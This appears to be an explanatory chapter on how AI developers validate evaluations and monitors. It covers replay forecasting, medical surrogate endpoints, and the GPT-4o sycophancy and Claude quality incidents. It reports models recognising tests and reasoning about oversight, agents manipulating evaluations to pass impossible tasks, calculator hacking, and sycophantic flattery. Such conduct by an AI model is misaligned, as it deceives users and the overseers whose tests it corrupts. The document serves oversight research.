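**Fixed test suites** give every version of a system the same prompts or tasks and score the results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists suites for mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and describes their results as a proxy for how useful a model will be. A suite is easy to repeat, but it covers only what its designers thought to include.

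In **replay**, testers take real conversations with the current version, remove the last answer and have the new version write another. **Simulated deployments** also imitate the system's surroundings, such as the files an agent can open and the responses its tools return. Anthropic reconstructed one of its hacking incidents in a simulation of this kind.

**Indirect measures** include user ratings, complaints and A/B tests, in which a company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares its results with the old version's. These measures come from real use, but they record how people reacted, which may have little to do with the target failure. They also detect rare failures poorly. If the company in the worked example tried a new version of its agent on 10,000 sessions, it would expect one unauthorised deletion at the old failure rate, and only two if the new version failed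 twice as often.

### What medicine requires of a substitute measure

Medical researchers have a similar problem. A trial that waits for patients to die is slow and needs many patients, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure. Researchers often justified a surrogate by its correlation with the true endpoint, but *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a stricter rule that a valid test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint.

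Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true endpoint. P(T | Z) is then the probability of T among patients who received treatment Z. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* gives Prentice's criteria as four statements, which in this notation are:

- The treatment affects the outcome: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T)
- The treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S)
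- The surrogate predicts the outcome: P(T | S) ≠ P(T)
- The surrogate captures the whole effect: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The capture criterion is a statement of conditional independence. Among patients with the same surrogate reading, knowing who received which treatment reveals nothing more about their risk. (Prentice's original version uses the death rate at each moment and the surrogate's whole history up to then.) To see why it matters, write the overall risk as the risk at each reading s, weighted by how common that reading is:

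P(T | Z) = Σ P(T | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z)

If the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the risk of death, the treatment can change that risk only by changing how common each reading is. Otherwise, the treatment can raise the death rate while the readings stay the same or even improve.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the standard example. After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, and doctors had drugs that suppressed those beats. By March 1989 the trial had recruited 2,309 patients, and one or another of three drugs had suppressed the irregular beats in 1,727 of them (75%). The trial randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo.

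The investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. *Final report CAST study* (Journal Watch, 1991) reports that after an average of 10 months, 63 of 755 patients on those drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. A doctor who looked only at the heart tracings would have called the treatment a success. Irregular beats did predict death, but the drugs also affected survival in a way that didn't show up in the beats.

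For an AI evaluation, Z is the change from one version to another, S is the test result and T is the target failure in deployment. A company can then check each criterion against its past releases.

| Criterion | Check on the evaluation | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The change affects the outcome | Include releases after which the real failure rate rose or fell | The real rate never moved, so nobody can tell whether the test follows it |
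| The change affects the test result | Compare test results for the same releases | Every version scores 99% |
| The test result predicts the outcome | Compare test results with failure rates in deployment | Versions with worse results fail no more often |
| The test result captures the whole effect | Compare the real failure rates of versions with equal results | Equal results, but different failure rates |

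Suppose the old and new versions of the agent in the worked example each delete a file without permission in two of 1,000 test tasks, but after release the old version causes 100 failures a month and the new one causes 300. The new version may lose track of the customer's instructions in long sessions, while all the test tasks are short. The test would then fail the capture criterion even if it had ranked every earlier version correctly.

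A surrogate is also valid only for particular treatments. Prentice notes that blood pressure might be a usable surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. A company should likewise say which kind of change a test is meant to judge. A test suite that ranks newly trained models well may be useless for detecting a fault in the servers that run them.

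*SPIRIT-Surrogate*, a guide to reporting such trials, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. The criteria are even harder for AI companies to apply, because a trial measures hundreds of patients while a test suite gives one overall result per version, so five releases supply only five comparisons. A company can therefore use the criteria to reject a bad test, but it will rarely have enough data to prove that a test is good.

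### Test inputs that differ from real use

OpenAI has compared test results with models' behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from one model's deployment and had its successor generate new answers before its own release. An AI grader labelled these answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about using a tool. After the release, the researchers ran the same grader on real traffic and compared the rates of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

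OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

Replay was also better than Challenging Prompts, one of OpenAI's usual test suites, at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay gave the right direction in 12 of 13 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7, about as good as chance. The suite also consists of real prompts, but OpenAI chose them because earlier models had answered them badly, which seems to have made them unrepresentative.

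Replay had more trouble beating a simple forecast that nothing would change. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but no better on average. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a company learns which rates changed only after the release, so it can't decide beforehand to trust replay for those alone. Replay can still sometimes predict a new problem, which a forecast of no change never can.

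The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum but acts as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced the real rates. For the worst errors it didn't, so most of the error came from the replay software rather than from changes in what users asked. The researchers suspect that replay generated answers through a different pipeline from the live product, and say they have since fixed this.

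Two features of the study make its forecasts look somewhat better than they should. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the rates observed in deployment, but the forecasts included a change they made to the method after the model's release. They also used the same grader before and after deployment. If that grader missed half of all failures both times, the forecasts would look just as accurate, but the true failure rate would be twice as high as either the forecast or the observed rate.

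The method can't measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Unauthorised deletions in the worked example happen in one in 10,000 sessions, which is common enough to measure. A replay of 100,000 sessions would contain about 10 of them at the old failure rate. The monitor would flag eight, along with 100 harmless sessions, and reviewers could read all 108.

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because giving an unreleased model live tools could cause the harm the company wants to forecast. For its internal coding agents, OpenAI had a second AI model simulate the tools' responses. This simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services. Williams and colleagues then gave a third model, the judge, two endings for the same session and asked it which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6%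 of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, where 50% is chance. However, the researchers had improved the simulator against this judge over eight rounds. They strengthened the judge as well, but a different one might detect differences it missed.

Outside researchers can replay only public conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that Anthropic's outside researchers also used. Its forecasts of misbehaviour were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work than for the others. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had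 no more than two messages from the user. WildChat may be good enough for ordinary chat, but an auditor shouldn't use it to estimate how an agent will behave.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also recognise a test from its artificial inputs. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to create a file called "solution.py".

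A model can identify a test without behaving differently in it. The study's measure of "metagaming", which is reasoning about how the model is being overseen, bears more directly on whether behaviour changes. Metagaming appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 62% of transcripts from tests for scheming and 76% from tests for reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. According to an AI grader, the reasoning was also more likely to affect the model's decisions in these tests than in replayed conversations. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of tests for misaligned behaviour.

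A drop in how often a model writes that it is being tested is hard to interpret. According to the news site Forkast, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it was in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for an earlier checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised as many and mentioned it less often. GPT-6 Astra has greater control over its written reasoning, which will make such percentages even less informative.

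A company that already has a deployed version can check for this problem without reading the agent's reasoning. If the agent in the worked example fails once in 10,000 sessions in real use, then 50,000 test tasks should produce about five failures, and the chance of none is under 1%. Seeing no failures would be strong evidence that the test differs from real use, but it wouldn't show whether the agent recognized the test or the tasks were easier.

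### Training and selecting for a good score

Training a model to improve a measure can break the link between the measure and what it stands for. OpenAI classes calculator hacking as reward hacking, which is a failure of this kind. Agents may also cheat during a test. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* tested four models in 24 scenarios and found that, when a task was impossible, they often manipulated the evaluation to pass it, sometimes despite an explicit ban. GPT-5-mini did this consistently and Llama 4 Maverick rarely. This was a small experiment for a university course, so its rates mean little outside those scenarios. Still, passing a test that an agent can manipulate is not evidence that the agent did the work.

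A company can cause a milder version of the problem by choosing the best score. Suppose engineers try 20 sets of instructions for an agent on the same 1,000 tasks, and each set has a true success rate of 90%. By chance, the best of the 20 will typically score about 91.8%. The engineers would ship it as an improvement of nearly two points, although it is no better than the others. Testing the chosen set on tasks not used to choose it would correct the mistake.

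### OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's offline tests of the update were generally positive, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Nothing in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

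Experienced OpenAI staff also try each model by hand before a launch. Some of them said that this model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the test results over these impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Part of the explanation is that the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's A/B tests also measure thumbs ratings, so the company was judging the update partly by something it had trained the model to improve. A rise in ratings was therefore poor evidence that the answers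 were better for users.

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. From the start of the rollout, OpenAI took about three days to detect the problem and about five to remove the new version.

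OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, hallucination and a flawed personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only indirect or qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised sycophancy tests, greater weight for hands-on testing, an optional early trial for some users and more detailed notes on small updates. These changes address the gap, but OpenAI hasn't reported how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so outsiders can't tell whether blocking a launch whenever testers felt uneasy would stop mostly bad updates or mostly good ones.

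### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) concerns the machinery that runs Claude. The model itself hadn't changed, but three overlapping faults made some of its answers worse:

- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August worsened this, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of requests.
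- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- **Lost words.** On 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates), new code exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip. The model's most likely next word could drop out of consideration. An earlier workaround had hidden the fault until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the cause.

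Anthropic normally tests such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, then spot-checks them and releases them to a small group. These checks missed the problem users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

A hypothetical example shows how easily random variation in test scores can hide a fault like the misrouting. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, Claude normally answers 80% correctly, and misrouting a request halves its chance of success. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the score drops by 0.32 points, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1.3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop between two independent runs at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 245,000 questions in each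 run. If 16% were misrouted, the score would drop by 6.4 points and the fault would be obvious, provided the benchmark's requests went through the same routing as customers' requests. A log of which kind of server handled each request could have revealed the error directly.

Users began reporting worse answers in early August, before the benchmarks showed a decline. Anthropic couldn't distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback and only opened an investigation late in the month. The reports were also confusing because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none. Even when complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's routing change. Privacy controls slowed staff further by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

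On 2 September, Anthropic stopped the output corruption, which had begun eight days earlier. On 4 September, it deployed a fix for the misrouting, which had begun 30 days earlier, and removed the code behind the compiler fault from Claude Haiku 3.5. It removed that code from Claude Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing further user reports. The same day, it announced in its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), that staff had found the root causes.

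The company then developed evaluations that better separate working systems from broken ones and added a test for unexpected characters. It also said it would run quality checks continuously on production systems and build tools for investigating complaints without giving up privacy. Continuous checks should help most with faults like the misrouting, which a routine change made worse weeks after it began.

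### A similar failure in 2026

Complaints were again the main warning the next spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of them to three changes in its coding product and related tools:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude reasons less by default, to respond faster | 4 March | 7 April, after 34 days |
| A bug repeatedly deletes Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April, after 15 days |
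| An instruction limits the length of Claude's messages | 16 April | 20 April, after 4 days |

Anthropic's tests correctly showed that less reasoning made Claude slightly less capable. The company accepted this in return for speed, but users turned out to prefer the more capable, slower version. For this change, the tests were an accurate proxy, but Anthropic misjudged how much the loss of capability would matter to users.

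The deletion bug went undetected through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, one of them by hiding it in most sessions. It also affected only sessions that had been left idle, so a test made of short, uninterrupted tasks would never trigger it.

Anthropic tested the length limit internally for several weeks before the release, and none of the evaluations it ran showed a drop. During the investigation, staff ran a broader set of evaluations and removed the instructions one line at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. A suitable test therefore existed, but Anthropic hadn't used it before the release.

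The previous year's improvements mainly concerned the servers, while the 2026 changes affected the product built on top and left the API, through which developers use the models directly, unchanged. The episode therefore doesn't show that those improvements failed, but it does suggest that a company needs separate evidence for each layer it changes. Anthropic promised to run a broad suite of tests on every change to Claude Code's instructions, to gradually release changes that might reduce quality, and to have more of its staff use the same version as customers.

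In both years the complaints looked like ordinary variation because each fault affected only part of the traffic. Recording the version and server behind each complaint makes complaints easier to interpret. Suppose the company in the worked example normally gets 400 complaints a month about missing files, mostly from customers who moved the files themselves. A fault on a server that handles 5% of sessions adds 20 more, which is no larger than the usual chance variation in the monthly total. But that server would normally account for only about 20 complaints, give or take four or five, so 40 would stand out.

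## Checking a monitor against human judgement

The most direct way to test a monitor is to have people label some of the sessions it examined, then compare their labels with its flags. This works for failures common enough to turn up many times in a sample of about a thousand sessions. Unauthorised deletions occur in only one session in 10,000, so testing whether the monitor catches them requires other methods.

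Suppose the agent in the worked example also has a more frequent fault, the false claims of success that Advani studied. A second monitor checks for these claims and flags 120,000 of the month's 1,000,000 sessions, or 12%. The company wants to know what share of the false claims the monitor catches and how many there are in total.

### From labelling rules to recall

Labelling starts with written rules, which have to cover sessions where the wording suggests one label and the substance another. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) get dangerous help from AI models. Labellers had to judge a jailbreak's success by whether the response supplied usable harmful detail, regardless of whether it opened by refusing or agreeing to help. Rules for false claims would likewise have to specify whether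 "I've started the transfer" means that the transfer is complete.

A small pilot shows where the labelling instructions are unclear. Timm and colleagues had five people label the same 10 responses, discuss their disagreements and refine the instructions. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used a pilot of 40 cases to check labels in Thinkingbox, their simulated workplace for AI agents. They left those cases out of the final sample, which is sensible because the reviewers had already discussed them.

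Two people should then label every session without seeing each other's labels or the monitor's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used human labels to check an AI judge that matched recommended titles to a catalogue, but the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict. The paper acknowledges that this pulls people's labels towards the judge's, which can make the judge look more accurate than it is. When the two labellers disagree, they can agree on a reference label after discussion, still without seeing the monitor's verdict. The company should keep their original labels to measure how often they disagreed.

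The company also has to choose which sessions to label. Its reviewers can read 2,000 sessions a month, enough for two people to label the same 1,000. The monitor gives every session a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. The company can divide the scores into three bands and sample at random within each, taking more sessions from the bands where failures are likely while still checking low-scoring sessions for failures the monitor missed.

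| Monitor's score | Sessions in the month | Sessions labelled | Failures found | Estimated failures in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (flagged) | 120,000 | 250 | 155 (62%) | 74,400 |
| Middle | 180,000 | 250 | 20 (8%) | 14,400 |
| Low | 700,000 | 500 | 3 (0.6%) | 4,200 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 178 | 93,000 |

The last column is each band's failure rate multiplied by its number of sessions. The monitor flagged 74,400 of an estimated 93,000 failures, a recall of 80%. It also flagged 45,600 of the 907,000 harmless sessions, a false-alarm rate of 5%. The raw counts would give a recall of 155 out of 178, or 87%. This is too high because flagged sessions make up 25% of the sample but only 12% of the month.

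These figures need intervals, because another 1,000 sessions would give slightly different results. The low-band estimate is weak because it rests on only three failures. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate intervals that works well with small counts, gives an interval of 0.2% to 1.7% for the true failure rate in that band, or about 1,400 to 12,000 missed failures. Allowing for chance in all three bands, the 95% interval is roughly 72% to 86% for recall and about 4.2% to 5.8% for the false-alarm rate.

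A simple random sample of 1,000 sessions would have done almost as well here. It would have contained about 93 failures, giving an interval for recall of about 71% to 87%. Sampling by score helps more when failures are rarer, provided most of the missed failures score just below the threshold.

### Why agreement can mislead

Raw agreement is the share of sessions that two reviewers label the same way. If each reviewer marks 20 of 100 sessions as failures, but they both mark only 10 of the same sessions, they agree on those 10 and on the 70 that neither marked. Their raw agreement is therefore 80%. If each had picked 20 sessions at random, their raw agreement would still have been about 68%, because both would have marked about 4 of the same sessions and left about 64 of the same sessions unmarked.

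Cohen's kappa allows for this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A score this low is a reason to rewrite the rules before testing any monitor against the labels.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when failures are rare. If a failure occurs in 10 of 1,000 sessions, a broken monitor that never flags anything still agrees with human reviewers on the 990 harmless ones. Its raw agreement is 99%, but its recall is zero. The agreement expected by chance is also 99%, so kappa is zero.

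*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) reports a milder case, in a comparison of two automated methods for judging whether a model's answers were harmful. When the model had a basic safety instruction, harmful answers were very rare, and the two methods agreed 98.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.39. Without the instruction, raw agreement fell to 95.8% and kappa rose to 0.63.

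Kappa also depends on how common the failure is. The false-claims monitor, with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, has a kappa of about 0.66 when 9.3% of sessions contain a failure. If only 1% of sessions did, its kappa would be about 0.22 with the same recall and false-alarm rate. Those two rates are therefore better measures of what a monitor misses or wrongly flags, though kappa is useful for checking whether people understand the rules in the same way.

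### Correcting the monitor's count

A monitor that flags 12% of sessions has not shown that 12% contain failures, because it misses some failures and flags some harmless sessions. Epidemiologists have the same problem when an imperfect test measures how common a disease is. They call recall "sensitivity", and "specificity" is the share of healthy people the test correctly clears, or one minus the false-alarm rate. The two kinds of error combine as follows:

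apparent rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate, which gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an apparent rate of 12%, a specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.80, the corrected rate is 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. The numerator is the apparent rate minus the 5% of sessions that the monitor would flag even if there were no failures. The denominator is the difference between the monitor's flag rates on failures and on harmless sessions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes this difference is positive, meaning that the monitor does better than guessing.

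The labelled sample already gave a rate of 9.3% for its own month, so the formula is useful for later months, when nobody labels anything. If the monitor flags 15% of sessions the next month, the corrected rate is 0.10 / 0.75, or 13.3%. The corrected failure rate has then risen by more than 40%, although flags rose by only a quarter.

This assumes that the monitor's error rates haven't changed, which can be hard to verify. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula in a study of reviews of scientific papers. An AI classifier decided whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. Measured against human labels, its sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity was 91/94, and the study applied those rates to 65,704 pairs. But the labelled set contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so the paper calls its use of the same rates for those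 pairs plausible but untested.

An error in the specificity can also have a large effect on the corrected rate. If the false-claims monitor's specificity were 0.94 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate would be 8.1% instead of 9.3%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore gives a confidence interval with the corrected rate, and a way to divide the human labels between failures and harmless cases to make the interval as short as possible.

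For rare failures, no realistic number of labels is enough. The deletion monitor flags 1,080 of 1,000,000 sessions, an apparent rate of 0.108%. With a specificity of 0.999 and a sensitivity of 0.80, the formula correctly gives about 100 failures, but lowering the specificity to 0.9989 changes the result to (0.00108 − 0.0011) / 0.7989, or about minus 25 failures. To estimate the specificity to within 0.0001, the company would have to label about 380,000 harmless sessions, which would take its reviewers almost 16 years.

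*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports a real case of this. For one catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. Replacing a negative rate with zero would wrongly suggest that the study had found no failures.

#### The prediction-powered estimate

Another correction works directly from the difference between people and the monitor:

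estimate = monitor's rate on all sessions + average of (human label − monitor label) on the labelled sessions

Suppose people label a random sample of 2,000 sessions and find failures in 180 (9%), while the monitor flagged 230 of the same sessions (11.5%). The difference is −2.5 percentage points, so the estimate for the whole month is the monitor's 12% minus 2.5 points, or 9.5%. If the company samples by score, as in the table, it has to weight each band's difference by the size of the band.

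The human labels alone would have given 9%, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points. If 144 sessions are on both lists, the margin for the prediction-powered estimate is about 1.1 points. A refinement called PPI++ can reduce it further by giving the monitor less weight when it predicts the human labels poorly. The best weight here is about 0.6, which gives 9.3% with a margin of 0.9 points. This is a useful gain, but the estimate still depends mainly on the human labels.

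This method doesn't require the monitor's error rates to stay the same, because the labels come from the same sessions the company wants to count, but every new count needs new labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found in simulations that PPI++ was more reliable than Rogan–Gladen when the judge was poor, though a poor judge makes both less reliable.

Even so, it can't produce a reliable count of unauthorised deletions. In a random sample of 2,000 sessions, the monitor would flag about two, and people would probably find no failures. If the sample contained two false flags, the estimate would be 0.108% − 0.1%, or 80 failures a month, but a third false flag would change it to minus 420.

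A monitor's count can be nearly right even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. The false positives offset half of the false negatives, so the count was only 8 too low, but 24 verdicts were wrong. A company that uses flags to decide whose files to restore can't rely on the accuracy of the count.

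### How many human reviews to keep

Companies often compare an AI judge's ratings with people's once, find enough agreement and then use the judge alone. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects that this discards the human ratings and that agreement may vary greatly depending on what is being rated. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which weighted kappa between experts and AI ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across the 21 qualities they rated. Kim instead proposes a permanent arrangement in which the AI rates every case and people rate a random subset.

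For an average such as a failure rate, Kim's estimator works out as:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ [m + (d/π) × (y − m)]

N is the number of cases, and Σ sums over all of them. For each case, m is the human rating predicted from the AI's rating, y is the actual human rating, and π is the chance that the company selects the case for human review. d is 1 if a person reviewed the case and 0 otherwise, so an unreviewed case contributes only its predicted rating. If m is the monitor's verdict and every case has the same chance of review, the formula is essentially the prediction-powered estimate.

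Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust, because it gives a valid answer if either the predictions or the selection chances are right. The company knows the selection chances because it sets them, so a bad AI judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

The number of reviews depends on R², the squared correlation between the human ratings and those predicted from the AI's. Let n* be the number of human reviews that would give the desired precision with no AI at all. Rearranging Kim's formula gives the number of reviews n needed with the AI's help:

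n = (1 − R²) / (1/n* − R²/N)

Kim's example has a target of n* = 200 and an R² of 0.70. If the AI rates 2,000 cases, people need to review only 65 of them. Rating more cases with AI helps less and less, because the number people need to review never falls below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here.

The false-claims monitor has an R² of about 0.46, so with it the company would need about 1,090 human reviews to match the precision of 2,000 without it. The deletion monitor's R² is only about 0.06, because most of its flags are false. It would reduce the number of reviews needed to measure the failure rate by just 6%, but it is very useful for finding failures to fix.

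When the AI is more reliable on some subjects than others, people should review more of the cases where it is less reliable. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 cases, where R² is 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The most efficient design needs 94 reviews, 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. A badly balanced design needs 195 to reach the same target, 150 in the first group and 45 in the second. However, the best split saved at most 12.9% of reviews compared with sampling both groups at the same rate, in the scenarios Kim examined.

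The company has to estimate R² from a pilot, and if the pilot overestimates it, the company will plan too few reviews. If Kim's investigator plans for 0.70 but the true value is 0.40, the 65 reviews give the precision of about 106 human ratings, not 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value. The method also treats the human rating as correct and covers only one reviewer per case, so it doesn't replace the earlier work on labelling rules and agreement.

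### Three checks from 2026

Three recent studies tested AI judges against people. Li and colleagues checked whether the AI model that plays the customer in Thinkingbox made up facts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each judged 19,390 of its messages, then debated the cases they disagreed on. Timm and colleagues checked three automated evaluators, which had to agree before a jailbreak counted as successful. Broadwater and Broadwater checked the judge they had used on AIRBench, a collection of safety prompts.

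| | Li and colleagues | Timm and colleagues | Broadwater and Broadwater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 120 messages | 600 responses | 200 responses |
| Labellers for each case | Two | One, plus a second for 20% of cases | One, an author of the paper |
| Agreement between people | 95%, kappa 0.87 | Kappa 0.80 | None to measure |
| Flags that people confirmed | 53% and 50%, for the two reviewers | 96% | 81% |
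| Failures in the sample that the AI flagged | 100% | 76% | 76% |

The last row is not the recall to expect in use, because it depends on how many flagged cases each sample contained.

Li and colleagues sampled 60 flagged messages and 60 that had passed, although the AI judges had flagged only 6.3% of all messages. Both reviewers confirmed all 60 passes, but the 95% interval still includes error rates of up to 6% among passes. At that rate, the 18,106 messages that passed would include about 1,090 missed failures, compared with roughly 610 real failures among the 1,227 flagged. Recall could therefore be as low as about 36%.

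The sample is more informative about the flags, only about half of which were right. A count of flags would therefore overstate the problem unless the judges had also missed many cases. The sample also gave no sign that the debates improved accuracy. Claude Opus 5's initial labels matched the final human labels in 96 of the 120 cases, and the labels after debate matched in 94.

Timm and colleagues checked their human labels more thoroughly than most. Their evaluators and human labellers initially disagreed on 84 responses, of which 74 had been called successful jailbreaks only by the labeller and 10 only by the evaluators. Reviewers relabelled all 84 without seeing either verdict, and upheld the labeller's verdict in 58 of the 74 cases and 8 of the 10. With the new labels, the share of jailbreaks that the evaluators missed fell from 28.5% to 23.6% (interval 18.7% to 29.3%), and the false-alarm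 rate fell from 2.9% to 2.3%.

The effect was greatest where there were few cases. In the first round, the evaluators seemed to have missed all five successful jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, a miss rate of 100%. After relabelling, none of the five counted as a jailbreak.

However, relabelling only the disagreements can make the evaluators look better but never worse, because nobody rechecked the cases where a person and the evaluators had made the same mistake. Relabelling a random sample of the 516 agreements would have revealed some of these mistakes. The original sample also contained equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses for the two models that were easiest to jailbreak. If the evaluators flagged fewer than half of those models' responses overall, their true miss rate was probably above 23.6%.

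The AIRBench check has the weakest design. It used only one labeller, so nobody can tell whether the labeller or the judge was wrong in the 20% of cases where they disagreed. Agreement was only 74.1% in an earlier check, before the labeller had trained on the scoring rules, so the labeller's skill may have affected the result.

The sample also differs greatly from the full results. The judge flagged 45% of the sampled responses (90 of 200), but only 7.5% of all responses from one model and 0.6% from the other. Its false-alarm rate in the sample, calculated from the published figures, was 16% (17 of 104). That rate can't hold for the full results, because it would produce more flags than the judge raised. People also found failures in 23 of the 110 sampled responses that the judge had passed. If the same share of passed responses were failures for the model with the 7.5% flag rate, the judge's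 recall on that model would be about 24%, far below the published 76%. The passed responses in the sample may have been unusually difficult, in which case the true recall would be higher.

### When to check again

A new agent model is a strong reason to repeat the check, because a monitor's error rates can depend on which model it is judging. Fiedler had AI judges mark exam answers by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and measured each judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.64 and 0.67 on the two models' mathematics answers, but 0.18 and 0.53 on their biology answers. When Fiedler corrected both models' results with one shared set of error rates, one comparison ranked the worse model first with high confidence.

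The false-claims monitor could mislead the company in the same way. Suppose a new version of the agent makes just as many false claims but words them more convincingly, so the monitor's recall falls from 80% to 60%. The monitor would then flag 10.1% of sessions instead of 12%. With the old error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a failure rate of 6.8% instead of 9.3%, although the true rate had not changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a drop in recall, the company needs about 80 true failures from each version, which means randomly sampling about 870 sessions from each.

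Checking a new monitor takes less work if the agent and its users haven't changed, because the company can run the monitor on sessions that people have already labelled. It should do this after any change to the monitor's instructions or underlying model, and keep some labelled sessions that engineers never use for tuning.

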